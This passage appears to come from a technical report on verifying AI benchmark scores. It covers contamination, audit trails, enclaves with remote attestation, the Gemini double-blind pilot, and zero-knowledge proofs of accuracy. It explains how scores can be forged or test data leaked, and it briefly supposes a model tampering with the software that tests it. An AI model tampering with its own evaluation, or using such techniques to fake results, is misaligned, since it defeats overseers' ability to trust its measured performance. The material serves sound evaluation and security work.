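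Epoch AI replied in January 2025 that it should have been more open with them, and that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the o3 announcement. It said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI was also preparing a holdout set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

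Outsiders can't check a verbal promise about training, and the promise leaves other uses open. A developer can use solutions to choose between versions of a model or between prompts without training on them. The holdout set provides better evidence, but it has only 50 problems. If a model's true score is 25%, the 95% interval for its score on 50 problems extends about 12 points either side. If a model scored 25% on the shared problems and 15% on the holdout set, the difference could be due to chance.

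In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got about 10%. Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a better set-up or a different selection of problems, and the released model wasn't the same as the one OpenAI had announced. The lower score therefore doesn't show that OpenAI cheated in December, but because OpenAI had access to the solutions, the test couldn't rule out cheating either. The independent test was still useful because 10% was closer to what customers would get.

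Developer funding and developer access are separate problems. A developer can fund a benchmark without seeing the solutions, and testing a model through the developer's API requires sending the developer the questions but not the answers. If a developer has privileged access, the evaluator should disclose this with the first score, along with who owns the test items and who has seen which of them.

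The law is beginning to require outside audits. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI models, starting in 2028. This wouldn't help the hospital with a small company's X-ray classifier, so the hospital or the marketplace would have to demand an audit. Regular audits also make the auditor's income matter more, because a developer that chooses and pays its auditor each year can replace one that reports bad news.

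### "No leaderboard without an audit trail"

An independent evaluator can make mistakes, and readers need some way to find them. Ganhotra proposes a single norm, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every published score would come with a record of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the makers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would show a second score for that part. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks.

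Suppose an auditor finds 200 of the X-ray classifier's 1,000 test images in public collections. The listing would then give its accuracy on all 1,000 images and on the other 800. If these were 94% and 92.5%, the classifier would have got all 200 public images right, which would be a good reason to suspect that it had trained on them.

The case for independent testing starts with how people use scores. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers at large companies, which found that external benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. Ganhotra also imagines an engineering director who reorganises a team because of a "70% on SWE-bench Verified" score in a vendor's slides, without learning that the model may have seen some of the tasks in training. Developers often know about such problems. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 included a note about evidence of memorisation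 beside its SWE-Bench Pro score, and Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. Readers can tell from such a footnote that a score may be too high, but not by how much.

An audit trail also needs a record of the run. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a common format for these records, which are now scattered across incompatible files, papers and blog posts. Each record lists who ran the test, which model they used, how they accessed it, the settings, and what the metric means. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* cites LLaMA 65B, an older language model with published MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8. Without the settings, a reader can't explain the 15-point gap. The coalition offers a program that copies scores from its records to Hugging Face, with a link back to the full record. Before proposing a score, the program checks whether the model's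 page already shows a different one for the same task.

The coalition also gives a "verified" checkmark to organisations that submit results through their own Hugging Face accounts. Unlike Hugging Face's badge, this checkmark confirms only who reported a number, so a developer could earn it for a number it made up.

Records of runs cost much less than the runs themselves. The coalition has collected about 229,000 results and estimates that repeating them would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, or at most a few dollars each on average. Costs vary widely, however, and some runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost tens of thousands of dollars.

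The cost of human review is harder to reduce. OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified took at least 828 reviews, six for each task. If each review took an hour and cost $100, reviewing little more than a quarter of the benchmark would cost over $80,000. A large company can afford that, but many benchmarks come from university groups that can't. Under a strict version of the norm, the only tests left could be those that large developers pay for, which would bring back the problem of independence. A more affordable rule would require a full record of every run and human review of a random sample of items, with the sample size stated.

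Publishing a complete audit trail would also make the test items public, so they could not be reused. The evaluator can instead publish hashes of the records and give the full files to an auditor. *Every Eval Ever* makes the outputs for individual items optional, which makes records easier to share. But a spot check needs those outputs, because an auditor who reruns the test on one image has to compare the new result with the published one.

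## Running the test inside protected hardware

An auditor needs the developer's weights to rerun the model on even one X-ray, but if the developer does the rerun instead, the developer sees the X-ray. Both could keep their secrets if the test ran on a machine that neither could look into. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE), or enclave, comes close to this. It is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from all other software on the machine, including software the machine's owner controls. The developer sends in the weights, the tester sends in the images and labels, and the enclave returns the score.

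### How a TEE shows what it is running

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time a TEE starts, the chip creates a separate key, uses it to encrypt everything the TEE holds in memory, and destroys it when the TEE stops. A cloud company that examined its own memory modules would therefore find only scrambled data.

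Encryption alone doesn't tell the tester which program is inside. The machine's owner could have loaded one that copies the images to the developer. *Remote attestation* lets the tester check this before sending anything:

1. *Measurement.* Before each layer of software starts, the layer beneath hashes it. The layers run from the firmware through the operating system to the test program. A common way to combine the hashes is a running value, *r*ₙ = H(*r*ₙ₋₁, hash of layer *n*), so a change in any layer changes the final value.
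2. *Key pair.* The TEE creates a new pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but decrypting the data takes the private key, which never leaves the protected memory.
3. *Nonce.* The tester sends a *nonce*, a random number that serves only once.
4. *Signed report.* The chip signs a report that contains the measurement, the nonce and the TEE's public key.
5. *Checks.* The tester confirms that the signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificates, that the nonce is the right one and that the measurement has the expected value.
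6. *Upload.* The tester encrypts the images so that only this TEE can decrypt them, and sends them. The developer makes the same checks before sending the weights.

Without the nonce, the machine's owner could start the approved program, save its report, switch to another program and present the old report as current. If the signed report didn't include the public key, the owner could pass on a genuine report from another machine running the approved program, attach their own key, and then decrypt the images.

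The tester also needs to know what value to expect in step 5, because a measurement is only a long number until someone connects it to source code. Trask and colleagues therefore recommend *reproducible builds*, in which anyone who compiles the public source code gets the same file, bit for bit, and so the same measurement. The tester can let others compile the code and compare measurements, since one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substituted program.

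The lowest layers are an exception because the chip's firmware is closed, so outsiders can't rebuild it and have to trust the manufacturer. The report includes the firmware's version, and a tester can refuse machines with old versions. Trask and colleagues conclude that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to defeat the protection. It is reasonable to bet that they won't when they are separate companies, such as Google and Intel, but Amazon's TEEs, called Nitro Enclaves, rely on Amazon for both roles.

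### Attestable Audits

The hospital may come across the score a year later, when the TEE no longer exists and can't answer a nonce. It needs a signed record that it can check at any time. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a complete test procedure around such records. They assume that attackers may intercept and alter network traffic, or control the machine itself and copy its memory. Their design has six goals:

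| Goal | What it requires | How the design meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The record identifies the exact model | It contains a hash of the weights |
| Audit verifiability | The result belongs to an approved version of the test | The record contains a hash of the test code and data |
| Confidentiality | The weights and test data stay secret | Both arrive encrypted, and only the TEE can decrypt them |
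| Transparency | Outsiders can inspect the test environment | Its software, build scripts and hashes are public |
| Statelessness | Nothing from one session remains for the next | Each session gets a new TEE with blank memory and no permanent storage |
| Output verifiability | A user can tell that a reply came from the tested model | A signed record accompanies each reply |

Three protocols implement this. The first, *prepare*, is optional and is for models too large for the TEE. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the TEE *quantises* it (rounds its weights to save memory). The TEE returns the smaller model to the developer and publishes a signed record with the hashes of both versions, as evidence that the smaller model came from the original.

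The *audit* protocol runs the test, after the auditor and a regulator have agreed on the test code and data:

1. The TEE starts from a public software image, creates a key pair and publishes a signed report with the public key.
2. The developer checks the report and uploads the encrypted weights. The auditor does the same with the test code and data.
3. The TEE decrypts everything and runs the test in a *sandbox*, a closed-off area that keeps malicious code in either upload from interfering with the rest of the TEE.
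4. The test code returns a single overall result.
5. The TEE signs a record that links this result to the hashes of the model and the test, publishes it in a transparency log and shuts down.

The paper describes step 5 inconsistently. Its text includes the result in the signed record, but in the pseudocode the signature covers only the two hashes, and the result is published separately. A system built from the pseudocode would let a dishonest platform attach a different score to a genuine record. The published protocols also leave out protection against replayed messages, which Schnabl and colleagues say a real system needs.

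The *inference* protocol covers the live service. A new TEE downloads the audit records, and the developer loads the model into the TEE. If the hash of the weights doesn't match the audited one, the TEE shuts down. Otherwise, the user sends an encrypted prompt and receives a reply with a signed record that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit result. The hospital would then have evidence for each patient that the classifier with the 94% score had produced the output. If the outputs were poor, the hospital could show the records to a regulator. The audit runs only once, but the developer would have to run the whole service in TEEs for as long as it had customers.

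Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer using the *prepare* protocol can serve the full model while presenting the audit of the quantised one as a valid approximation. This is a weakness of the protocol, because the signed record establishes where the quantised model came from but not that the two models perform equally well, and they did not perform equally well in the paper's experiment.

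### What the prototype cost

That experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model with public weights, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The enclaves had no GPU, the type of chip that normally runs language models, so the model ran on ordinary processors (CPUs) with its weights rounded to 4 bits. Schnabl and colleagues used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU for knowledge, XSum for summaries of news articles, and ToxicChat for toxic replies. They also ran the same prompts on three set-ups without an enclave, two on CPUs and one on a GPU with 16-bit weights.

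| | Enclave, 4 CPU cores | No enclave, 4 CPU cores | No enclave, 8 CPU cores | No enclave, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

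On the same number of cores, the enclave made the model only 10% slower. Each token cost 2.2 times as much, mainly because the enclave needed a machine that cost twice as much to rent. Using a CPU instead of a GPU raised the cost per token far more, by a factor of about 22 even without an enclave. Together, the two make the enclave about 48 times as expensive as the GPU ($5.80 against $0.12). The paper's introduction and conclusion give the prototype's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this is the ratio for a CPU without an enclave.

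Suppose ChestReader, the invented language model from earlier, ran at these speeds and wrote 2,000 tokens about each of the 1,000 X-rays. The enclave would take almost 13 days and cost about $116, while the GPU would take less than three hours and cost $2.40. Most developers could afford the $116, but 13 days is a long wait for one run, and the specification calls for five.

The original X-ray classifier is much easier to test this way. Image classifiers are typically hundreds of times smaller than this language model and process each image in one pass, so a CPU enclave could probably finish the test within minutes. Trask and colleagues report that MedPerf, a platform for testing medical AI, has already evaluated encrypted medical imaging models in a TEE on Google's cloud.

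The enclave had no clear effect on accuracy. The model scored 51.4% there, between the two other CPU results, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the small differences among the three to randomness in the model's choice of words. They attribute the 7.5-point gap between the enclave and the GPU to the rounded weights and a difference in how much text the model could take in at once. About a tenth of the enclave's replies to MMLU questions had no readable choice of letter, and excluding them raises its accuracy to 57.4%. In a separate comparison that counted only readable replies, a 4-bit model got 56.2% right and an 8-bit model 57.5%, so rounding may explain only part of the gap. Whatever the cause, an audit of the small model would have told a customer little about the full model's exact accuracy.

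### Confidential GPUs

Newer hardware removes most of the CPU slowdown. NVIDIA's H100, a GPU for data centres, has a confidential mode that extends the protected area from the CPU to the GPU and encrypts the data that pass between them. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) cites Mohan and colleagues, who tested an H100 with an Intel processor and found that these encrypted transfers were the main cause of delay. When a language model runs on a single GPU, its weights are transferred only once, at the start. Later transfers are mostly short pieces of text, so the delay should matter little in a long test.

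Estimates of the remaining overhead differ widely, and neither group below measured it. Trask and colleagues put it at under 5%, citing NVIDIA. Schnabl and colleagues guessed in 2025 that a production system with confidential GPUs might still cost five times as much as an ordinary one, compared with 48 times for the prototype.

Large models generally need GPUs. *LLMs in Cloud* also cites tests of Llama 2 in which CPU enclaves couldn't read the weights of the 70-billion-parameter version from memory fast enough to be practical. Some models are too large for a single GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that confidential computing didn't yet work across several. In 2026, Trask and colleagues still listed support for clusters of many machines as a next step.

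A confidential GPU also adds a manufacturer to the chain of trust. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), for example, uses Intel's software to attest the CPU and an NVIDIA service to attest the H100 GPU. A tester has to check both attestation reports, because a genuine CPU could pass the test images to a GPU that isn't in confidential mode.

### The pilot by Google DeepMind and AVERI

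Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced on August 27, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test a proprietary model inside protected hardware. The auditing institute AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial language model, without seeing its weights, and Google wasn't supposed to see the test prompts. The prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. They were requests for dangerous or harmful material, for example about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. MLCommons had held them in reserve, and no model had ever processed them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own secret prompts.

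Both used a machine on Google's cloud with an Intel TEE and one H100. PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined, coordinated the two sides. An earlier trial in 2024 involved Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, that trial used only public material (the old model GPT-2 and part of a biology dataset), so neither side risked exposing a real secret.

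The procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers the prompts and any test code.
2. One party rents the machine and starts the TEE. This gives it the power to switch the TEE off, but no other privilege.
3. Each party requests a signed report and checks which software the TEE has loaded.
4. If necessary, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the test, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
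5. Each uploads its secret files and its code, and may black out parts of the code.
6. Each reviews what it can see of the other's code and approves it.
7. The TEE runs the test once both have approved, and sends the result to the recipients they have chosen.

Schnabl and colleagues assumed that the model's code could be public while the weights stayed secret. Google wanted to keep some of its code secret too, but hidden code might send out the evaluator's prompts. Trask and colleagues' solution relies on the fact that even secret code consists of elementary operations that aren't secret, such as adding two tables of numbers. A program inside the TEE can check that the hidden parts call only operations from an approved list, none of which can reach the network. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code can't send the prompts anywhere, without knowing what the code does.

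The pilot didn't fully achieve this. Some proprietary operations remained because rewriting Gemini to use only open-source ones was too much work. AVERI accepted this, knowing it could neither inspect the proprietary operations nor check them against the list. The operating system inside the TEE was open source, but outsiders couldn't reproduce the exact build because the process uses Google's private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, whereas Trask and colleagues recommend a design in which each party verifies the report for itself.

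These gaps matter more because a TEE is meant to protect its users from the machine's owner, and Google owned both the cloud and the model being tested. Isaac and colleagues write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports a weaker claim, that Google would have had to misuse hidden code or its own attestation service to see them. That is still much better protection than an ordinary API test provides.

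MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which summarises AVERI's report on the pilot, says that AVERI gave Google a confidential assessment with a small amount of quantitative data, and that nobody published a score. The public therefore learned nothing from the pilot about how safe Gemini is. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the replies, so a signed report from the TEE could show which software produced the replies, but readers would have to trust AVERI's grading. A test with fixed correct answers, such as the X-ray test, can avoid this by computing the score inside the TEE.

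Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing, though they give no figures for either. AVERI took no payment for the work, according to MINT Research, and it refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts free use of their models. Its director, Miles Brundage, has suggested that larger programmes could use pooled industry funding, or let companies pay for an audit but not choose the auditor.

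Trask and colleagues use "double-blind" to mean that neither side sees what the other brought. The name does describe that, but "mutually confidential" would be clearer. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the researchers who assess them know who received the drug. AVERI's graders knew that they were reading Gemini's replies, so their opinion of Google could have influenced how they graded doubtful ones. A test closer to the medical meaning would mix replies from several models and remove the models' names before grading.

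TEEs also make it possible to run safety tests that measure activity inside the model, which an API doesn't reveal. Tinfoil (2026), a company that offers TEEs as a service, describes working on such tests with the Brussels think tank Pour Demain. The auditor's code works directly on the weights inside the TEE, and the auditor receives only the results.

### Attacks on chips and keys

Researchers have broken the protection of TEEs several times. Schnabl and colleagues cite three kinds of attack. *Side-channel attacks* infer secrets from indirect signs, such as patterns in the encrypted memory. *Active attacks* disturb the protected program while it runs, for instance by interrupting it. *Memory aliasing* makes two addresses refer to the same place in memory. Manufacturers can repair many such flaws with new firmware, and a tester can then refuse machines without it. But the update doesn't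 help a developer whose weights leaked before anyone knew of the flaw.

Many of these attacks require control of the machine, and some require physical access to it. A developer who runs the TEE on its own premises has both, along with plenty of time and a strong motive to attack it. The hospital should therefore prefer a test on the cloud of a company that sells neither the classifier nor a rival product.

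A stolen signing key is more serious than a leak from one test, because anyone who has a chip's private key can put a valid signature on a report of a test that never took place. A thief who gets the keys the manufacturer uses to certify its chips can also certify chips that don't exist. The manufacturer can revoke keys after discovering a theft, but verifiers then need a way to tell genuine old reports from forged ones. A public log with reliable dates helps, because a report logged before the theft can't have been forged with the stolen key.

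Few outside assessments of these systems have been done so far. CENSUS's *challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for ai* examined the type of Google machine used in the pilot, with H100 GPUs, and found that attestation and isolation worked as intended. It also criticised the firmware, whose source code isn't available. The machine measures the firmware, so a tester can see that it hasn't changed but can't find out what it does.

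### The approved program can still be wrong

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes running a language model that helps score research proposals inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Bicakci stresses that attestation certifies which model and scoring rules processed the input, not that the decision was good. Similarly, if both sides approved a scoring program that inflates a model's test accuracy by counting unreadable replies as "negative", the TEE will sign the inflated score and every check will succeed.

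Errors in approved software can also expose secrets. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two break-ins at companies that run language models for customers inside TEEs. At one, a server was in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At the other, attackers exploited a flaw in a widely used open-source program running inside the TEE. The hardware worked in both cases. Volunteers had reviewed the second company's software for months and had noted the missing password that helped the attackers, but they overlooked the flaws that made it dangerous. Publishing the source code is of limited use if few experts read it, and Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these services depend on.

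Measurement also normally covers the software only as it was loaded. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tampered with the software testing it, the hash would change and the machine would stop at once. This would require the TEE to keep measuring its software during the run. They also warn that someone with a remote login could change the code after the TEE has signed its report, so the operating system must not allow remote logins.

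### Test items that leave with the result

The result has to leave the TEE and can leak secrets, but a single number is fairly safe to release because it contains so little information. An accuracy on 1,000 images can take only 1,001 values, or just under 10 bits. A malicious test program could use those bits to reveal nine of the labels instead of reporting the true score, or to leak a tiny part of the weights. At 10 bits a run, copying a model with eight billion 16-bit weights would take almost 13 billion runs.

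Longer outputs are riskier. If the developer receives the classifier's output for every image and is told whether each output was right, the developer learns all 1,000 labels. A written assessment of a language model may quote or paraphrase the prompts that the model handled badly, and a developer could train even on a paraphrase. The parties should agree in advance on the exact form of the result, including the number of decimal places. They should also limit the number of runs, because repeated scores leak labels from a TEE as they do from a leaderboard.

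In the inference protocol, customers can send any prompts they like, and with enough replies they may be able to reconstruct part of the developer's model weights. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge this as a remaining gap. Any model that customers can query has the same problem, with or without a TEE.

### Running the test on two vendors' hardware

A verifier who doubts one chip maker can ask for the same test to be run on hardware from two, such as Intel and AMD, and accept the score only if both signed records agree. Schnabl and colleagues note that this strengthens integrity but weakens secrecy. A cheat has to break both systems to get a false score accepted, but only one to steal the weights or the images.

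Suppose two manufacturers' systems each have an independent 5% chance of being secretly broken. The chance both are broken is 0.05² = 0.25%, and the chance at least one is broken is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

| | One system | Two systems, each running the whole test | One machine with a CPU and a GPU from different makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone could forge the score | 5% | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Someone could steal the secrets | 5% | 9.75% | 9.75% |

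The last column applies to machines like the one in the Google pilot, which also have parts from two manufacturers. But the test depends on both parts at once, so a flaw in either can endanger both the score and the secrets. The 5% figure is hypothetical, and real flaws may not be independent, since similar designs can share a weakness.

The second run makes most sense when there is little left to steal, for example when the model's weights are public and the tester is about to retire the test set. The developer of a closed model with valuable weights may well refuse it. The tester can protect most of the images by running the full test on one system and a random sample of 100 images on the other, as in a spot check, but the weights would still have to go to both systems.

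## Proving a score with a zero-knowledge proof

A test in protected hardware requires the developer to send its weights to a machine that someone may have secretly broken into. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer runs the classifier on its own computers, and the weights never leave them. The developer then publishes the score with a short file, the proof. Anyone can check this file without trusting the developer, a cloud company or a chip maker. In the basic version, the test images and their labels are public.

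### Public input and private witness

The developer acts as the *prover* and the hospital as the verifier. Both know the *public input*, which consists of the 1,000 labeled images, the commitment to the weights and the claimed score. Only the developer knows the *private witness*, which consists of the weights and the random string used in the commitment. The developer must convince the hospital that it knows weights that match the commitment and classify 940 of the images correctly.

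*ZKP-FedEval* (2025) defines three properties that such a proof needs. *Completeness* means that an honest prover with a true statement convinces an honest verifier. *Soundness* means that a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false statement. *Zero knowledge* means that the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. Cryptographers prove zero knowledge by describing a *simulator*, a program that produces realistic records of the exchange without having the weights. The simulator can do this only because it chooses the verifier's random challenges itself, which a real prover can't do. If nobody can tell its records from real ones, the real ones can't contain usable information about the weights.

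Basic soundness isn't enough for a test score, because it only ensures that suitable weights exist. A hash is much shorter than the weights, so a huge number of possible weight files share any given hash, and some of them would probably classify all 1,000 images correctly, even if nobody could ever find them. The developer therefore has to prove that it *knows* such weights. A *zk-SNARK* (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) can prove this in a single short message.

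Fiore (2024) explains in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Secure and Private Machine Learning* that the commitment matters as much as the proof. To prevent cheating, the proof must be sound and the commitment binding. If the weights must stay secret, the proof must also be zero-knowledge and the commitment hiding.

### Turning a model into additions and multiplications

Many proof systems work on an *arithmetic circuit*, a fixed list of additions and multiplications. Its numbers run from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is a large prime, often with more than 70 digits. Results of *p* or more wrap round to the start, like hours on a clock, so *p* − 5 can stand for −5. Each step gives an equation, or *constraint*, that the developer's numbers must satisfy.

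A model's weights are usually fractions, so the developer multiplies them by a fixed scale and rounds them to whole numbers. With a scale of 4, a weight of 0.74 becomes 2.96, which rounds to 3. Real systems use much larger scales. Multiplying two of these scaled numbers gives a result with a scale of 16, so the circuit has to divide by 4 before the next layer of the network. A circuit can't do this division directly, so the developer supplies a quotient *q* and a remainder *r*, and the circuit checks that the number being divided equals 4*q* + *r* and that *r* is between 0 and 3.

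These divisions were a major bottleneck, according to Peng and colleagues. In 2022, Kang and colleagues reduced the computation that the divisions require by using special constraints, each of which covers a whole sum of products and the division that follows. Theirs was the first single-message method to work for networks that classify ImageNet pictures.

Most of a neural network's computation is matrix products, which are made up of long sums of weights times inputs and suit a circuit well. EZKL, the open-source toolkit that South and colleagues use, keeps a running total for each sum. A constraint requires every new total to equal the previous total plus a weight times an input.

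Networks also apply functions that aren't sums of products, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A circuit can handle ReLU with a *lookup table* that lists the correct output for every allowed input. The developer then proves that each pair of input and output appears in the table. Alternatively, the circuit can use *bit decomposition*, where the developer supplies a number's binary digits and the circuit reads the sign from one of them.

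Some operations are harder to check in a circuit. Suppose the circuit has to confirm that 7 is the largest of the numbers 3, 7 and 5. EZKL subtracts 6, one less than the claimed maximum, from each number, which gives −3, 1 and −1. ReLU turns these into 0, 1 and 0. Since every result is 0 or 1, none of the numbers is greater than 7, and since at least one result is 1, the list contains a 7. The circuit would reject a claim of 5, which produces a 3, and a claim of 8, which produces only zeros.

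### A test of four items, worked by hand

Suppose a developer has trained a tiny classifier with weights of 0.74 and −0.52, which become 3 and −2 at a scale of 4. For an item with the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, it computes the score *s* = 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ and outputs "positive" if *s* is zero or more. The test set has four items. The circuit below follows the outline that Peng and colleagues give for verifiable testing:

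1. *Recompute the hash.* The circuit takes the private weights and the private random string *r* and computes H(*r*, 3, −2).
2. *Compare it with the commitment.* The result must equal the public value *c*. If the developer tries to use other weights, this constraint fails.
3. *Run the model.* The circuit computes *s* for each item.
4. *Read off the prediction.* In this example *s* is always between −16 and 15, so *s* + 16 fits into five binary digits, and the first digit is 1 exactly when *s* is zero or more. The developer supplies the digits. The circuit checks that each digit *b* satisfies *b*(*b* − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 do, and that together they make *s* + 16.
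5. *Compare it with the label.* For a prediction *u* and a label *y*, both 0 or 1, the product *uy* is 1 only for a true positive. Likewise, *u*(1 − *y*) is 1 only for a false positive and (1 − *u*)*y* only for a false negative.
6. *Count and output the metric.* The circuit adds up these products and computes the score from the totals.

| Item | *x*₁, *x*₂ | Label | *s* | *s* + 16 in binary | Prediction | Result |
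|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 1 | 1 | 10 | 11010 | 1 | True positive |
| 2 | 3, 2 | 1 | 5 | 10101 | 1 | True positive |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 0 | 4 | 10100 | 1 | False positive |
| 4 | 1, 4 | 0 | −5 | 01011 | 0 | True negative |

Three of the four predictions are right, so accuracy is 75%. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 4 / 5 = 0.8. To avoid the division, the developer states F1 as a fraction *a*/*b*, here 8/10, and the circuit checks the cross-multiplied equation:

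2TP · *b* = *a* · (2TP + FP + FN)

Both sides equal 40. If the developer claimed 0.9, the left side would still be 40 but the right side would be 9 × 5 = 45.

The X-ray classifier's F1 is exactly 160/220, or 8/11, which rounds to 0.727. With *a*/*b* = 727/1,000, the two sides are 160,000 and 159,940, a difference of 60, so an exact check would reject an honestly reported score. The circuit can instead accept a difference of up to 110, half of 220, which is the most that rounding to three decimals can cause.

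A small omission in a circuit can let a developer prove a false score. Suppose the programmer leaves out the check in step 4 that each digit is 0 or 1. For item 3, the developer can then submit the "digits" 0, 0, 0, 0 and 20. They still make 20, but the first one is now 0, so the false positive becomes a true negative and the classifier gets a perfect score. The circuit must also check that the denominator of F1 isn't zero. If a test set has no positive items and the model never outputs "positive", both sides of the F1 equation are zero whatever F1 the developer claims. A proof shows only that the circuit's constraints hold, so someone has to check that those constraints describe the intended test.

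### How a short proof covers a long calculation

The hospital could check each constraint if it had all the intermediate numbers, but those numbers would reveal the weights. Proof systems instead turn the constraints into statements about polynomials, which a verifier can test at a few random points. One widely used method, the *sumcheck protocol*, lets the verifier confirm a total without adding up its parts.

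The four results above are 1, 1, 0, 1, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and the developer claims that they add up to 3. If the items are numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, the formula *f*(*x*, *y*) = 1 − *x* + *xy* gives each item's result from its two digits, *x* and *y*. The developer commits to this formula first.

1. The developer adds up over *y* only and sends *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*, 0) + *f*(*x*, 1) = 2 − *x*. The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 2 + 1 = 3.
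2. The verifier picks a random value for *x*, say 5, and computes *g*(5) = −3. The developer sends *h*(*y*) = *f*(5, *y*) = −4 + 5*y*, and the verifier checks that *h*(0) + *h*(1) = −4 + 1 = −3.
3. The verifier picks a random value for *y*, say 7, and computes *h*(7) = 31. The developer reveals *f*(5, 7), which is also 31, and proves that this value comes from the committed formula.

If the developer claimed a total of 4, it would have to send a different line in step 1, such as 3 − 2*x*. Two different lines meet at one point at most, and the developer has practically no chance of guessing the random values because there are so many numbers to choose from. A random *x* would therefore almost certainly leave the developer with a second false claim, which the committed formula would expose in step 3. As before, the developer commits before the verifier issues its challenge. In a single-message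 proof, a hash of everything sent so far replaces the verifier's random choices.

Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 1,000 results takes ten rounds and a sum of a billion takes thirty. This is why checking a proof can take much less work than running the model. The exchange above isn't zero-knowledge, because *g* and *h* reveal something about the results. Real systems add random masks to prevent this.

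### From decision trees to image networks

The first proofs of accuracy covered decision trees, which classify an item by checking one feature after another until they reach a *leaf* with the answer. zkDT, from 2020, relies on each item following only one path through the tree. Peng and colleagues explain that the circuit for one item grows with the length of this path and the number of features. Many items pass through the same nodes, so zkDT uses a single step to check all the nodes that the test set reaches. For a tree with 1,029 nodes and 5,000 test items, producing a proof took 250 seconds, or 0.05 seconds per item.

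Later work improved on this by storing the tree as a table with one row per leaf. Each row lists the conditions for reaching its leaf. The developer proves that a row belongs to the committed table and that the item meets the row's conditions. The developer's work then no longer grows with the size of the tree.

Neural networks are harder because every item passes through the whole network. ZEN (2021) was one of the first compilers that convert a network into an efficient circuit, and it can prove either a single output or an accuracy. It rounds numbers in a way that suits proofs and packs several small numbers into one of the very large numbers the circuit uses, so that one multiplication can replace several. In decimals, for example, 3,000,005 × 7 = 21,000,035, which contains both 3 × 7 and 5 × 7.

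*zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) focuses on convolution, the main operation in many image classifiers, which slides a small grid of weights across a picture. The results of a convolution are the coefficients of a product of two polynomials. In one dimension, sliding the weights (1, 2) across the inputs (3, 4) gives 3, 10 and 8, and (3 + 4*Z*)(1 + 2*Z*) = 3 + 10*Z* + 8*Z*². A verifier can test this at a single value of *Z*. With *Z* = 10, 43 × 21 = 903 = 3 + 100 + 800. An earlier system, vCNN, used the same idea. *zkCNN* combines it with a new sumcheck protocol, and for large pictures the developer needs fewer steps to prove a convolution than to compute it.

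| Design | What the proof covered | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDT | Accuracy of a decision tree on 5,000 items | 250 s | 15.6 s | 287 KB |
| ZEN | Small image networks | 147 to 4,710 s | 0.02 to 0.47 s | 192 bytes |
| zkCNN | One output of VGG16, a network with 15 million weights | 88.3 s | 0.06 s | 341 KB |

The rows describe different tasks on different machines, so they aren't a ranking. The summary published with *zkCNN* gives a fairer comparison, reporting that zkCNN was 213 times as fast as ZEN on the same small network and the same kind of pictures. It also gives an estimated speed-up of 1,264 times over vCNN.

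Liu and colleagues also proved VGG16's accuracy, but only on 20 images, which is too few for a precise estimate. If 19 of the 20 outputs are right, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from 75% to almost 100%.

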